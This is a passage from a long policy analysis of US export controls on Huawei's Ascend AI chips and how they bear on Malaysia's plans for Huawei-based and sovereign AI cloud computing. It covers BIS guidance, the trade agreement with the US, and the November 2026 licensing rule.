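The government therefore most likely withdrew the remarks because it was concerned about Washington, and needed to withdraw them because it had coordinated poorly. It is less clear whether American officials had to ask for the retraction. A call from Bloomberg about Huawei's chips, a week after the warning and two weeks into trade talks, might have been enough to make an official withdraw the remarks without any instruction. The later report of a private rebuke makes direct pressure more plausible, but without a date for the rebuke, it remains unproven.

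### Skyvast after the launch

MITI's statement did not cancel Skyvast's project, and the ministry did not claim the authority to cancel it. CRN Asia wrote afterwards that the private initiative was proceeding, but cited no new purchase or comment from Skyvast. Developing Telecoms wrote that it was unclear whether Skyvast would continue with another manufacturer's accelerators.

On the day of the launch, Skyvast's data-centre company, Skyvast Data, also signed a memorandum with a subsidiary of VSTECS, a listed Malaysian distributor of computer equipment with more than 4,000 resellers. VSTECS (2025) announced that it would be Skyvast's national distribution partner, selling rented accelerator time and AI services to businesses and public institutions. The announcement gives no sales target or contract value. It also names no chipmaker, so the arrangement could have survived a change of supplier.

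No later report appears to show how many accelerators Skyvast installed, whose they were, or whether the government offices listed as early users kept using the service. There also seems to be no announcement that Skyvast cancelled or postponed its target of 3,000 accelerators by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's September 2026 article mentions the original announcement but does not describe any installed system.

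With less than a month of 2026 left, Skyvast has probably missed the target of 3,000 accelerators by a wide margin. It rented out computing power, and a company with that many accelerators to rent would normally advertise them. A small cloud could still be running unnoticed in Cyberjaya, since a private company has no duty to publish its purchases.

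## The US warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, six days before Teo's speech, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a notice about Chinese AI accelerators. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The notice, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), applies to buyers and users as well as sellers, and to companies in any country.

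BIS argues that US export rules cover a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes in China and sells to a Malaysian customer, because American technology went into making it. It says that someone made or moved the chip without the licence those rules require, and that anyone who knowingly buys or uses it afterwards commits a separate violation.

### How US rules come to cover a Chinese chip

The US put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in May 2019. Anyone sending Huawei an item covered by US export rules then needed a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse applications by default. This cut Huawei off from many American products, but foreign factories could still use American machines to make chips for it.

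BIS closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The rule already existed in other forms when BIS amended its *Export Administration Regulations* in May 2020 to add a version for Huawei and its listed foreign affiliates. That August, BIS widened the Huawei version to cover foreign-made items that go into any part or equipment Huawei produces, buys or orders, according to the Federal Register (2020).

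The rule's text, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, sets one test for the product and another for the customer. An item meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a "major component" is such a product. A major component can be any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, even if a company outside the US built it. One essential machine based on such US technology can therefore bring a Chinese factory's chips under US rules. An item meets the customer test if the supplier knows that Huawei will use it in its own products or is a party to the deal.

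Another version of the rule covers advanced computing chips, whoever designed them. It applies to chips classified as 3A090, the code for powerful AI accelerators, when they go to certain countries or to companies headquartered in China. It also covers technology that a Chinese company develops for chip production, such as the design files it sends to a factory. BIS cites both versions in the Ascend guidance.

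BIS writes in the guidance that Chinese chips of this class "likely" depended on American software, technology or equipment, but it gives no evidence about how any particular Ascend chip was made. The assumption is reasonable because much of the software and machinery for making advanced chips contains American technology. It would be wrong, however, for a chip that a Chinese factory had made without any of the listed technology.

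### The violation at the factory

BIS then says that a licence was probably needed when the Chinese designer sent its files to the factory, and again when the factory delivered the finished chips. Huawei's involvement in any transaction along the way can also create a licence requirement. These requirements can apply even if everything happens inside China, because US rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports.

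BIS is unlikely to license such work, given how it treats Huawei. It concludes that making the chip without authorisation "likely involved one or more violations". Any such violation would have occurred before a Malaysian customer approached a seller. As with stolen goods, a buyer who had no part in the violation could still commit an offence by knowingly acquiring the chip.

### General Prohibition 10

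The rule that applies to buyers is the last of ten general prohibitions in BIS's *Part 736*, which dates from 1996 and has changed since. It bars dealings such as selling, financing, ordering, buying, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item covered by US export rules when the person knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Some of the other prohibitions have exceptions that let companies proceed without a licence, but this one has none.

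A related provision in BIS's *Part 764* covers negotiations to facilitate any of these dealings, so a company could in principle break US rules by negotiating an order for Ascend chips, even if it never placed the order.

A buyer's liability depends on what it knows. US export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and they allow BIS to infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also tells companies to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances in a transaction. The definition of knowledge explains why BIS used the words "high probability" in the Ascend guidance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to everyone in the US and abroad that the chips probably came from a violation. A Malaysian company that bought a 910C in April 2025 could plausibly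 have said that it knew of no violation, but this would have been much harder for a company that bought one in June, after the guidance was issued.

By giving buyers notice, the guidance makes it easier for BIS to prove what they knew. BIS would still have to show that US rules covered the chip and that someone had violated them.

### What BIS put in the guidance

BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and presumes that General Prohibition 10 applies to all three. The list is illustrative, and the same reasoning covers any 3A090 chip from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is not on the list, but its performance would almost certainly bring it under 3A090. Malaysia could not avoid the problem by ordering that chip, or by buying complete servers instead of separate accelerators.

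A buyer can try to overcome the presumption. BIS advises anyone planning to deal in these chips to confirm with the supplier that two authorisations exist, one for sending the production technology to the factory and one for delivering the chips from it. A Malaysian buyer following this advice would be asking Huawei to show that the US government had approved production of Huawei's main competitor to Nvidia's chips. Huawei probably could not show this, and the buyer would then know more about the likely violation.

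BIS makes one exception, for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities. It gives destructive testing as an example and refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit). Malaysian engineers could probably test a 910C in a laboratory without much risk. Running a trial service for ministries or negotiating a bulk order would be riskier, even if officials called it an evaluation.

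The penalties BIS mentions are imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions". Under BIS's enforcement rules, criminal penalties require a wilful violation and can reach $1 million per offence and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Civil fines do not require wilfulness, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 they can reach twice the value of the transaction.

### Guidance and binding rules

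The guidance sets out how BIS thinks existing regulations apply to a group of products. It did not amend those regulations or create a new offence. To bring a case against an Ascend user, BIS would have to charge a violation of the regulations, and the accused could dispute BIS's reading of them. BIS states that its general advice on red flags "does not change or interpret" the export rules. The Ascend guidance interprets the rules and has no such disclaimer.

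Law firms have described its effect in stronger terms. Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling, financing or servicing the three named chips, for Americans and foreigners alike. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes it as effectively requiring a licence for any use. This is sensible advice for a company that does business in the US and does not want to litigate the question, but it slightly overstates the law, because a presumption, unlike a prohibition, can be challenged.

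### From "anywhere in the world" to "risks"

BIS's first press release went further than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS replaced that text within three days, since Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* noted on 16 May that an updated version was out. The replacement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May. It refers to guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

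The change has very little legal effect, because a press release can't make something legal or illegal and General Prohibition 10 stayed the same. The guidance also still applies to people "in the United States and abroad", so it still has worldwide reach without the deleted phrase. The new wording is more accurate. The original treated every use as a violation, regardless of what the user knew or how the factory made the chip, and it ignored the exception for testing. The revision is broader in one respect, since it covers other Chinese chipmakers as well as Huawei.

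The change mattered more for diplomacy. The US and China had announced a truce in their tariff war on 12 May, the day before BIS published the guidance, so it was an awkward time to declare that nobody in the world could use Huawei's best chips. BIS does not seem to have explained the revision, so any link to the truce is a guess. By the time Teo spoke, BIS had softened the wording and no longer asserted that every Ascend user was breaking the law, but her project still involved a known legal risk.

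### The repeal of the Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the guidance the same day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, that rule would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on the weights of AI models. The rule sorted countries into tiers, and Malaysia was not in the top tier.

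The two decisions served the same commercial policy. Repealing the Diffusion Rule would make American accelerators easier to buy, and the guidance made Chinese ones riskier. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS also complained that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Together, the decisions weakened the argument that Malaysia needed Huawei because Washington was rationing Nvidia's chips.

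The announcement implied a much faster repeal, but BIS left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations for 18 months while declining to enforce it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, removed most of it. In the accompanying press release, BIS (2026) restated its commitment to "the global adoption of American technology". Yet the new rule also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, exempting American-headquartered companies. A Malaysian company could reasonably conclude that Washington was discouraging it from buying either American or Chinese chips.

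### China's reply

On 19 May, China's commerce ministry acknowledged that the US had changed the wording of its press release, but said the guidance itself was still discriminatory. Two days later, it accused the US of abusing export controls and warned that any organisation or individual that carried out or helped carry out the US measures could be breaking Chinese law.

The ministry cited China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The law forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and allows the injured party to sue in a Chinese court. Huawei could in theory sue a customer that cancelled an Ascend order because of the guidance. A judgment would be most useful against a company with assets or business in China.

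China's threat is weaker than the American one for a Malaysian buyer. A company that chooses Nvidia because the chips are faster, or because its own programmers already know the software, is not implementing sanctions. A company is at risk mainly if it breaks an existing contract and cites American law as the reason. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to keep quiet about their motives, which makes it harder to tell from public statements how much the US guidance has influenced them.

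### What a Malaysian operator would risk

The sovereign AI cloud is a more realistic test of these rules than the Skyvast project, because it has public money and a large operator, TM. The 910C, reportedly the chip under evaluation, is one of the three BIS names. TM's links to the state would not exempt it, because the export rules define a "person" to include companies, governments and government agencies.

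If TM bought the chips, the legal risk would extend to the other organisations involved. The table lists what each might do and which of its US connections would probably matter most.

| Participant | Dealings that General Prohibition 10 covers | Likely US connection |
|---|---|---|
| TM | Ordering, buying, storing and using the chips | Nvidia accelerators and other American technology |
| A bank | Financing the order | Dollar payments and business in the US |
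| A reseller or installer | Selling, transporting or servicing the servers | American products it also sells |
| Ministries using the cloud | Using the chips through TM's service | Government purchases of American technology |

Prison is the least likely penalty for anyone in Malaysia. American prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation and get the accused into a US court, and trying a ministry or its officials would raise difficult questions of state immunity. The risk is higher for executives who travel to the US.

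Losing access to American technology would be far more serious for TM. BIS can issue a denial order, which restricts a company's access to items covered by US export rules. BIS's general prohibitions require suppliers in other countries to obey such an order too, so TM could not get around it by buying through a dealer in Singapore. TM needs Nvidia accelerators for its AI computing service, as well as network equipment, spare parts and software updates, many of them American. A full denial order could cost TM much more than it would save by choosing Huawei.

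Washington would have reasons to hold back, because American cloud companies in Malaysia need reliable local networks and crippling TM, the national telecoms company, would hurt them too. But BIS can write a narrower order, and it has other options that do not depend on General Prohibition 10. The US can add a company to the Entity List for acting against American national security or foreign policy interests, without first proving an export violation. Since November 2026, it has also been able to refuse TM a licence for its next batch of Nvidia accelerators.

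These discretionary powers make the guidance more effective than its legal status suggests. TM might have a reasonable argument that BIS could not prove where a particular 910C came from or which machines made it, but winning it would not entitle TM to an export licence.

The risk is smaller for a company with little American business. BIS would have few ways to punish a new Malaysian firm that only ran Ascend servers, borrowed in ringgit and employed no Americans. The government could try to protect TM by giving the work to such a firm, but TM would have to stay out of the financing, storage and servicing, and the ministries using the system would still be exposed. Setting up a company for this purpose could also look like evasion, which US export rules prohibit separately.

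### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

BIS does not appear to have publicly punished anyone for using an Ascend chip in the 19 months after it issued the guidance. It could be investigating privately, and settlements often come years after the conduct. But BIS has had many possible targets. Huawei's Chinese customers use its 910C chips openly, so by BIS's reasoning many Chinese companies are violating General Prohibition 10.

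BIS has practical reasons not to act against large Chinese technology companies over chips they use at home. Doing so would endanger the trade truce, and some of these companies already have limited access to American technology. A foreign customer that still depends on Nvidia would be easier to pressure and a more useful example to others. The lack of cases in China is therefore only weak reassurance for Malaysia. It also doesn't make past use safe, since US authorities generally have five years to bring a case and a later administration could be more willing to bring one.

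Washington acted against companies in the region over AI chips in November 2026, when it added seven firms to the Entity List. Goh (2026), in *US AI chip blacklist*, reports that Malaysia urged its data-centre operators to cut ties with them. The firms include Singapore's Megaspeed, and Goh links the listings to tighter controls on AI chip exports, not to any use of Ascend. Johari, the trade minister, had also told operators on 18 November to comply with the new American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Neither response concerned Huawei's chips, but both suggest that Malaysia is unlikely to defy Washington for a company that has lost access to American technology.

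BIS promised to update its list of Chinese chips "as needed", but the published guidance still names only the original three. There is no sign that BIS has withdrawn the guidance or turned it into a regulation. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) treated the guidance as current in September 2026.

The November rule may have strengthened the American case, although it does not mention the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips. If a 910C was made with American technology, that rule appears to cover it even when it is sent to Malaysia, and BIS now requires a licence to send such chips there. Shipping a 910C from China to TM without a licence would then be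 a violation. BIS would still have to show that the factory had used American technology, but it would no longer need to prove that someone had broken the rules while making the chip.

The stated reason for the new requirement is the risk that buyers might divert chips to China. BIS has not publicly applied it to chips coming from China, but a Malaysian buyer would be unwise to rely on that. In May 2025, the buyer's risk came from what had probably happened in a Chinese factory, which the buyer could claim to know very little about. Under the November rule, the risk may also come from the delivery, which the buyer would have arranged.

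## Malaysia's dependence on US chips and trade terms

Washington can also pressure Malaysia without mentioning Huawei, because Malaysia needs Nvidia's accelerators for its data centres and American customers for its factories. The US was Malaysia's largest export market in 2024, buying RM198.65 billion of goods, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Semiconductors accounted for RM56.2 billion of that, or 28 times the budget of the sovereign AI cloud.

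### Diversion and the request of March 2025

The US government's main complaint about Malaysia has been diversion, in which chips are sent on from their declared destination to a buyer, usually in China, who could not legally have ordered them. Malaysia is building dozens of data centres and so has an ordinary reason to import thousands of AI chips, which makes suspicious orders hard to spot. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had been sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's government said it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

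In March 2025 Zafrul, then the trade minister, told the Financial Times that the US had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. The US wanted to confirm that the servers reached the data centres that had ordered them and stayed there. Zafrul said he had formed a task force with Gobind to tighten the rules on data centres, and warned that enforcement would be harder than it sounded. Customs officers can record a server's arrival, but checking that it stays in place requires later visits to the data centre.

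Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips inside Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there. Tracking shipments would not have detected this, because the chips never left the data centre.

### The draft US rule and Malaysia's permits

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining them through intermediaries. The draft would have let companies from the US and some friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for a few months, and it included exceptions to protect the region's chip-packaging plants. Officials had not settled the text, and the department's Bureau of Industry and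 Security (BIS) did not publish a rule of this kind for another 16 months.

On 14 July 2025, ten days after the report, MITI began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or move them through the country to another destination. It relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list when the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. Exporters had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. MITI said it was closing a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

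The timing suggests that MITI hoped to show Washington that the draft rule was unnecessary. The ministry could also have been finishing work that began with the request in March. No official has publicly explained the choice of date.

The permit applied only to US-origin chips leaving Malaysia. A Chinese company could therefore still rent accelerators in Johor, and a Malaysian company could import Huawei's accelerators for its own use without a permit. MITI was helping to enforce US controls on US chips, which is a much smaller concession than agreeing to avoid Chinese chips.

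### What Malaysia agreed to in October 2025

Malaysia came closer to that larger concession on 26 October 2025, when Anwar and Trump signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. The American Presidency Project has published the main text, without the annexes, as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Article 5.2 would require Malaysia, through its own regulatory process, to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia would also have to ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means supplying customers with goods that the controls stop American companies from selling.

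Under another paragraph of Article 5.2, Malaysia would cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions of its nationals" with companies on the Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. "Transactions" would ordinarily include buying from Huawei as well as selling to it, so this clause could cover an order for Ascend accelerators even if BIS could not prove that the chips broke US rules. However, Malaysia would have to cooperate only in ways consistent with its own law, and "with a view to" is much weaker than a promise to ban such purchases.

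Article 5.1, on economic security, drew more criticism in Malaysia but is less relevant here. It applies when the US imposes a tariff, quota or other import restriction on a third country for economic or national security reasons. After receiving notice, Malaysia would have to address the shared concern by adopting a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agreeing on a timeline for one. The Ascend guidance restricts dealings in chips and is not an import restriction, so it would not by itself trigger this article.

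Article 6.2 may also apply to TM because of its links to the state. The article would require state-owned or state-controlled enterprises to buy and sell on commercial grounds and bar them from discriminating against American goods and services. If it did apply, TM could defend choosing Huawei on price but would have trouble defending rejecting Nvidia for being American. This may be why someone familiar with the government's thinking described the September 2026 decision to Bloomberg as purely commercial, although there are simpler explanations.

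MITI played down these obligations. In its questions and answers, updated eight days after the signing, it wrote that Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate to control sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law. The article does put Malaysian law first, but MITI left out the requirement to align with American controls. Its account of Article 5.1 is easier to defend, since Malaysia could argue that an American concern was not a shared one. Zafrul made a similar case to Parliament, saying that the text contained "guardrails" and that Malaysia would act only "if necessary", according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*.

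Malaysia got very little on chips in return. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering its export controls. The main text does not guarantee a supply of Nvidia accelerators, and Article 7.4 lets either country impose new tariffs for national security reasons. Malaysia's main benefit was a 19% tariff, down from the 24% Washington had announced in April 2025.

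### Whether the agreement was in force by September 2026

The US-Malaysia trade agreement was still not in force in February 2026. The US government called it "legally binding" in USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, but under Article 7.2 it takes effect 60 days after the two countries notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not completed its procedures when the US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Two days later, Johari, who had succeeded Zafrul as trade minister, said Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it, according to The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026).

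In March Johari went further, saying of the US trade agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (The Star, *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The government withdrew the statement the next day and then confirmed it again on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. Neither country had sent a formal notice of termination, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). By July Johari was promising to consult MPs before deciding on ratification, which suggests the government still considered ratification possible (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

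The agreement had been signed, and there is no sign that it had been ratified or abandoned by 7 September, when Bloomberg reported the Huawei evaluation. Article 5.2 did not legally prevent Malaysia from buying Ascend chips at that point, but an order would have clearly signalled that Malaysia did not intend to honour the article if the agreement took effect.

The US could put pressure on Malaysia without the agreement. After the court's decision, it used another law to impose a flat 10% tariff limited to 150 days, and in March it opened investigations into Malaysian overcapacity and forced labour, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* (2026). On 24 July, the US announced a new 10% tariff on 60 countries, including Malaysia, for failing to ban imports made with forced labour (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia among 60 nations hit by new 10pct US tariff* (2026)). Yusof's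 *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026) reported that Malaysia's rate was lower than those of its regional rivals but depended on promised labour reforms, and that the overcapacity investigation could still lead to a higher rate.

Malaysia was considering Huawei's chips while the US was deciding how heavily to tax Malaysian exports. The investigations did not formally concern accelerators, but MITI handled both subjects and its officials could hardly have ignored the connection. The dispute was still open on 26 November, when Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports Johari saying that Malaysia would keep negotiating into the first quarter of 2027 to hold its total tariff to 19%. That was the rate in the agreement he had declared void eight months earlier. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) quotes him arguing that Malaysia should keep the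 benefit of having signed early.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced its new chip rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and a separate licence for data centres anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

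The licence requirement for the five countries depends on where the buyer has its headquarters. An American cloud company can bring accelerators into Malaysia without a licence if it meets the rule's reporting requirements, while TM or YTL needs a licence for the same hardware. This is awkward for a government that wants a sovereign cloud, because the easiest way to get Nvidia's newest chips into Malaysia is now through an American company, and American companies are subject to the US Cloud Act. Anwar's objection to that law was a reason for choosing a Malaysian operator.

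The data-centre requirement restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small share of a large Johor site's capacity. Operators already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt.

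Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. A Malaysian operator that thought its chip rentals were legal may therefore have to worry about past business as well as future chip orders.

In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions imposed over a dispute about data centres would also affect Malaysian exporters that have never handled AI chips.

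Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data-centre contractor, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November after the news, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reported that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, had told Bloomberg that the coming restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia and hit Malaysia especially hard. The rule's effect on Malaysian buyers depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants and how long it takes, and it is too early to judge after three weeks.

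The rule can't be the reason Malaysia was evaluating Ascend chips in September, because BIS issued it more than two months later. Malaysian officials knew about the 2025 draft and might have expected a similar rule, but no one has publicly linked that expectation to the evaluation. Little of the American pressure described here had legal force when Bloomberg published its report, as the table shows.

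| Measure | Date | Status on 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US request to track Nvidia shipments | March 2025 | A request with no published legal terms |
| Draft US rule on Malaysia and Thailand | Reported 4 July 2025 | Never issued in that form |
| Malaysian permit for exporting US AI chips | 14 July 2025 | In force, but did not cover imports of Huawei chips |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | Signed 26 October 2025 | Unratified and not in force |
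| US licence rule for five countries | In force 19 November 2026 | Not yet issued |

### Anwar's reply

Anwar responded in an interview with the South China Morning Post published on 24 November. He had given it before meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the previous week. He accepted that Washington could set terms for American companies. He called a ban on their exports to China "fair" and said Malaysia would observe it, according to AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026). But he said Malaysia would still work with Chinese investors and companies. He denied leaning towards China, but said he generally found Beijing easier to deal with because of cultural and regional ties.

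The distinction lets Malaysia comply with American rules without endorsing them, by treating them as terms between Washington and American companies. This works for Nvidia's sales contracts but not for the Ascend guidance, which BIS applies to a Malaysian company buying from a Chinese one, with no American company involved. AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention that case.

Anwar repeated the position in Parliament on 1 December. He said Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the US, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition and deals mainly with chips entering Malaysian data centres. Anwar may have been describing a demand from private talks, since he said he had discussed the matter with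 Trump in Manila, or he may have confused two subjects. He also said Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets.

On the day Anwar spoke, the Malaysian government was still seeking clarification from Washington before implementing the controls (Ariffin, 2026, *US chip curbs*). It has also asked the US for a list of Nvidia's buyers, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). This suggests that Malaysia lacked a complete list of its own 20 months after Washington asked it to monitor every shipment. On 6 December Anwar said he had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could be at risk. He also said, "We are still negotiating."

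### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of friendly countries meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Singapore attended the launch, but Malaysia did not.

Malaysia's position since then is harder to establish. *Pax Silica*, Wong Chun Wai's column in The Star of 26 November 2026, describes the country as determined to stay neutral. That would be an odd description of a member, but it is a columnist's judgement and not a government decision. Membership would be hard to reconcile with Anwar's promise to keep working with Chinese technology companies, although it could bring easier access to American chips. Singapore's example is discouraging on access, since it attended the launch and still ended up on BIS's list of five countries.

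### Do the restrictions deter Malaysia from buying Huawei's chips?

Malaysia has far more to lose from American retaliation than it could gain from RM2 billion of cheaper accelerators. Its data centres have attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and its annual semiconductor exports to the US are worth many times the cloud's budget. The government has generally acted accordingly. It withdrew Teo's remarks about Huawei within two days, introduced export permits ten days after news of the draft rule, and told data-centre operators to comply with the November rule almost as soon as BIS released it.

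Only the first of these involved Huawei. Enforcing American rules on Nvidia's chips is in Malaysia's interest because it helps keep the supply open, and the government could enforce them while also buying some Chinese accelerators. The reversal of May 2025 is therefore the best evidence for deterrence, though the government only had to retract a speech.

The opposite argument is that the United States has made itself an unreliable supplier. The Biden administration planned to cap Malaysia's purchases, the Trump administration dropped the cap, officials drafted a narrower restriction within two months, and BIS imposed a broader one in 2026. Tariffs were just as unpredictable. A Malaysian official planning a cloud to last five years or more could reasonably want some accelerators whose supply did not depend on US policy. The timing offers some support for this argument, since Malaysia began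 seriously evaluating Ascend after more than a year of this uncertainty.

No Malaysian official appears to have cited unreliable supply as the reason for considering Huawei. Anwar's stated objection was to the US Cloud Act, which applies to American cloud companies regardless of the supply of Nvidia chips. In September 2026, Malaysian companies could still buy Nvidia accelerators without the licence that BIS began requiring in November. Fear of a future cut-off may have influenced the evaluation, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial.

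Both effects are probably real, but they influence different decisions. Uncertainty about American supply gives Malaysia a reason to study Huawei's chips and to tell Washington so, which carries little risk and might improve its terms. The threat to trade and Nvidia supplies matters more when Malaysia decides whether to buy. This would explain why Malaysia keeps returning to the idea, and it suggests that any purchase would be small and limited to government work, while private data centres would keep using American chips.

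The November rule could upset that balance because a Malaysian company now needs a licence whether or not it has ever dealt with Huawei. A threat to withhold chips deters a country only if it expects to receive them by complying. If BIS approves most applications quickly, TM will have a strong reason to protect its record by avoiding Ascend. If BIS refuses them or leaves them pending for months, TM will have less to lose by choosing Huawei, though it may need a licence for the 910C too.

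Private companies could decide differently from the government. Chinese companies that can no longer rent enough Nvidia accelerators in Johor might want Huawei's chips there, since some already use them in China. They would face the same American legal claims over Ascend, but many have less American business to protect than TM does. Anwar's refusal to exclude Chinese investors keeps such projects possible, and MITI told Parliament in July 2025 that private companies could choose their own AI technology. That freedom may narrow, since 박 reports that Malaysia said on 12 November it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips.

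## The government's RM2 billion sovereign AI cloud

Less than five months after MITI disowned the Skyvast project, the government announced its own national AI system. Anwar, who is also finance minister, presented the 2026 budget to Parliament on 10 October 2025. In one line of the speech, he said that MCMC would establish a "Sovereign AI Cloud" with "an investment of 2 billion ringgit" (Anwar, 2025, *Fourth MADANI Budget 2026*, official English text). The line was in a list of measures for making Malaysia an "AI Nation" by 2030, which also included almost RM20 million for the National AI Office. In that part of the speech, Anwar did not explain what the cloud was for, who would own it or when it should open.

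He did argue that Malaysians could not "remain as end-consumers" and had to become creators of technology, but he also praised Microsoft and Google for investing US$2.2 billion and US$2 billion, respectively, in cloud facilities in Malaysia. The written speech hardly reads as a break with American companies. He was blunter when he delivered it. According to The Star's *RM5.9bil allocated for R&D, development in the AI sector, says PM* (2025), he cited the US Cloud Act and told MPs, "We can no longer rely on the old ways," a remark that is not in the written passages on AI.

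### From a policy study to a budget line

Four weeks before the budget, the government said it had not decided whether it needed such a cloud. Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, told reporters that officials were studying a "sovereign cloud" policy because of the Cloud Act, according to The Sun's *Malaysia studies sovereign cloud policy to protect national data security*. Media Selangor's *Govt looks into sovereign cloud policy to protect national data* (2025) dates his remarks to 13 September. Anwar announced the project on 2 October after a meeting of the digital economy council he chairs, according to Bernama's *Govt To Establish Sovereign AI Cloud To Strengthen National AI Capabilities*. Ministers probably settled on the project before working out many of its details, though Fahmi may have known more in September than he told reporters.

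In those weeks the "sovereign cloud" became a "sovereign AI cloud", which requires different hardware. In September, Fahmi was worried about who could access stored data. Ordinary servers in a Malaysian data centre can address that without accelerators. The government has to choose between Nvidia and Huawei only because it also wants to run AI on the data.

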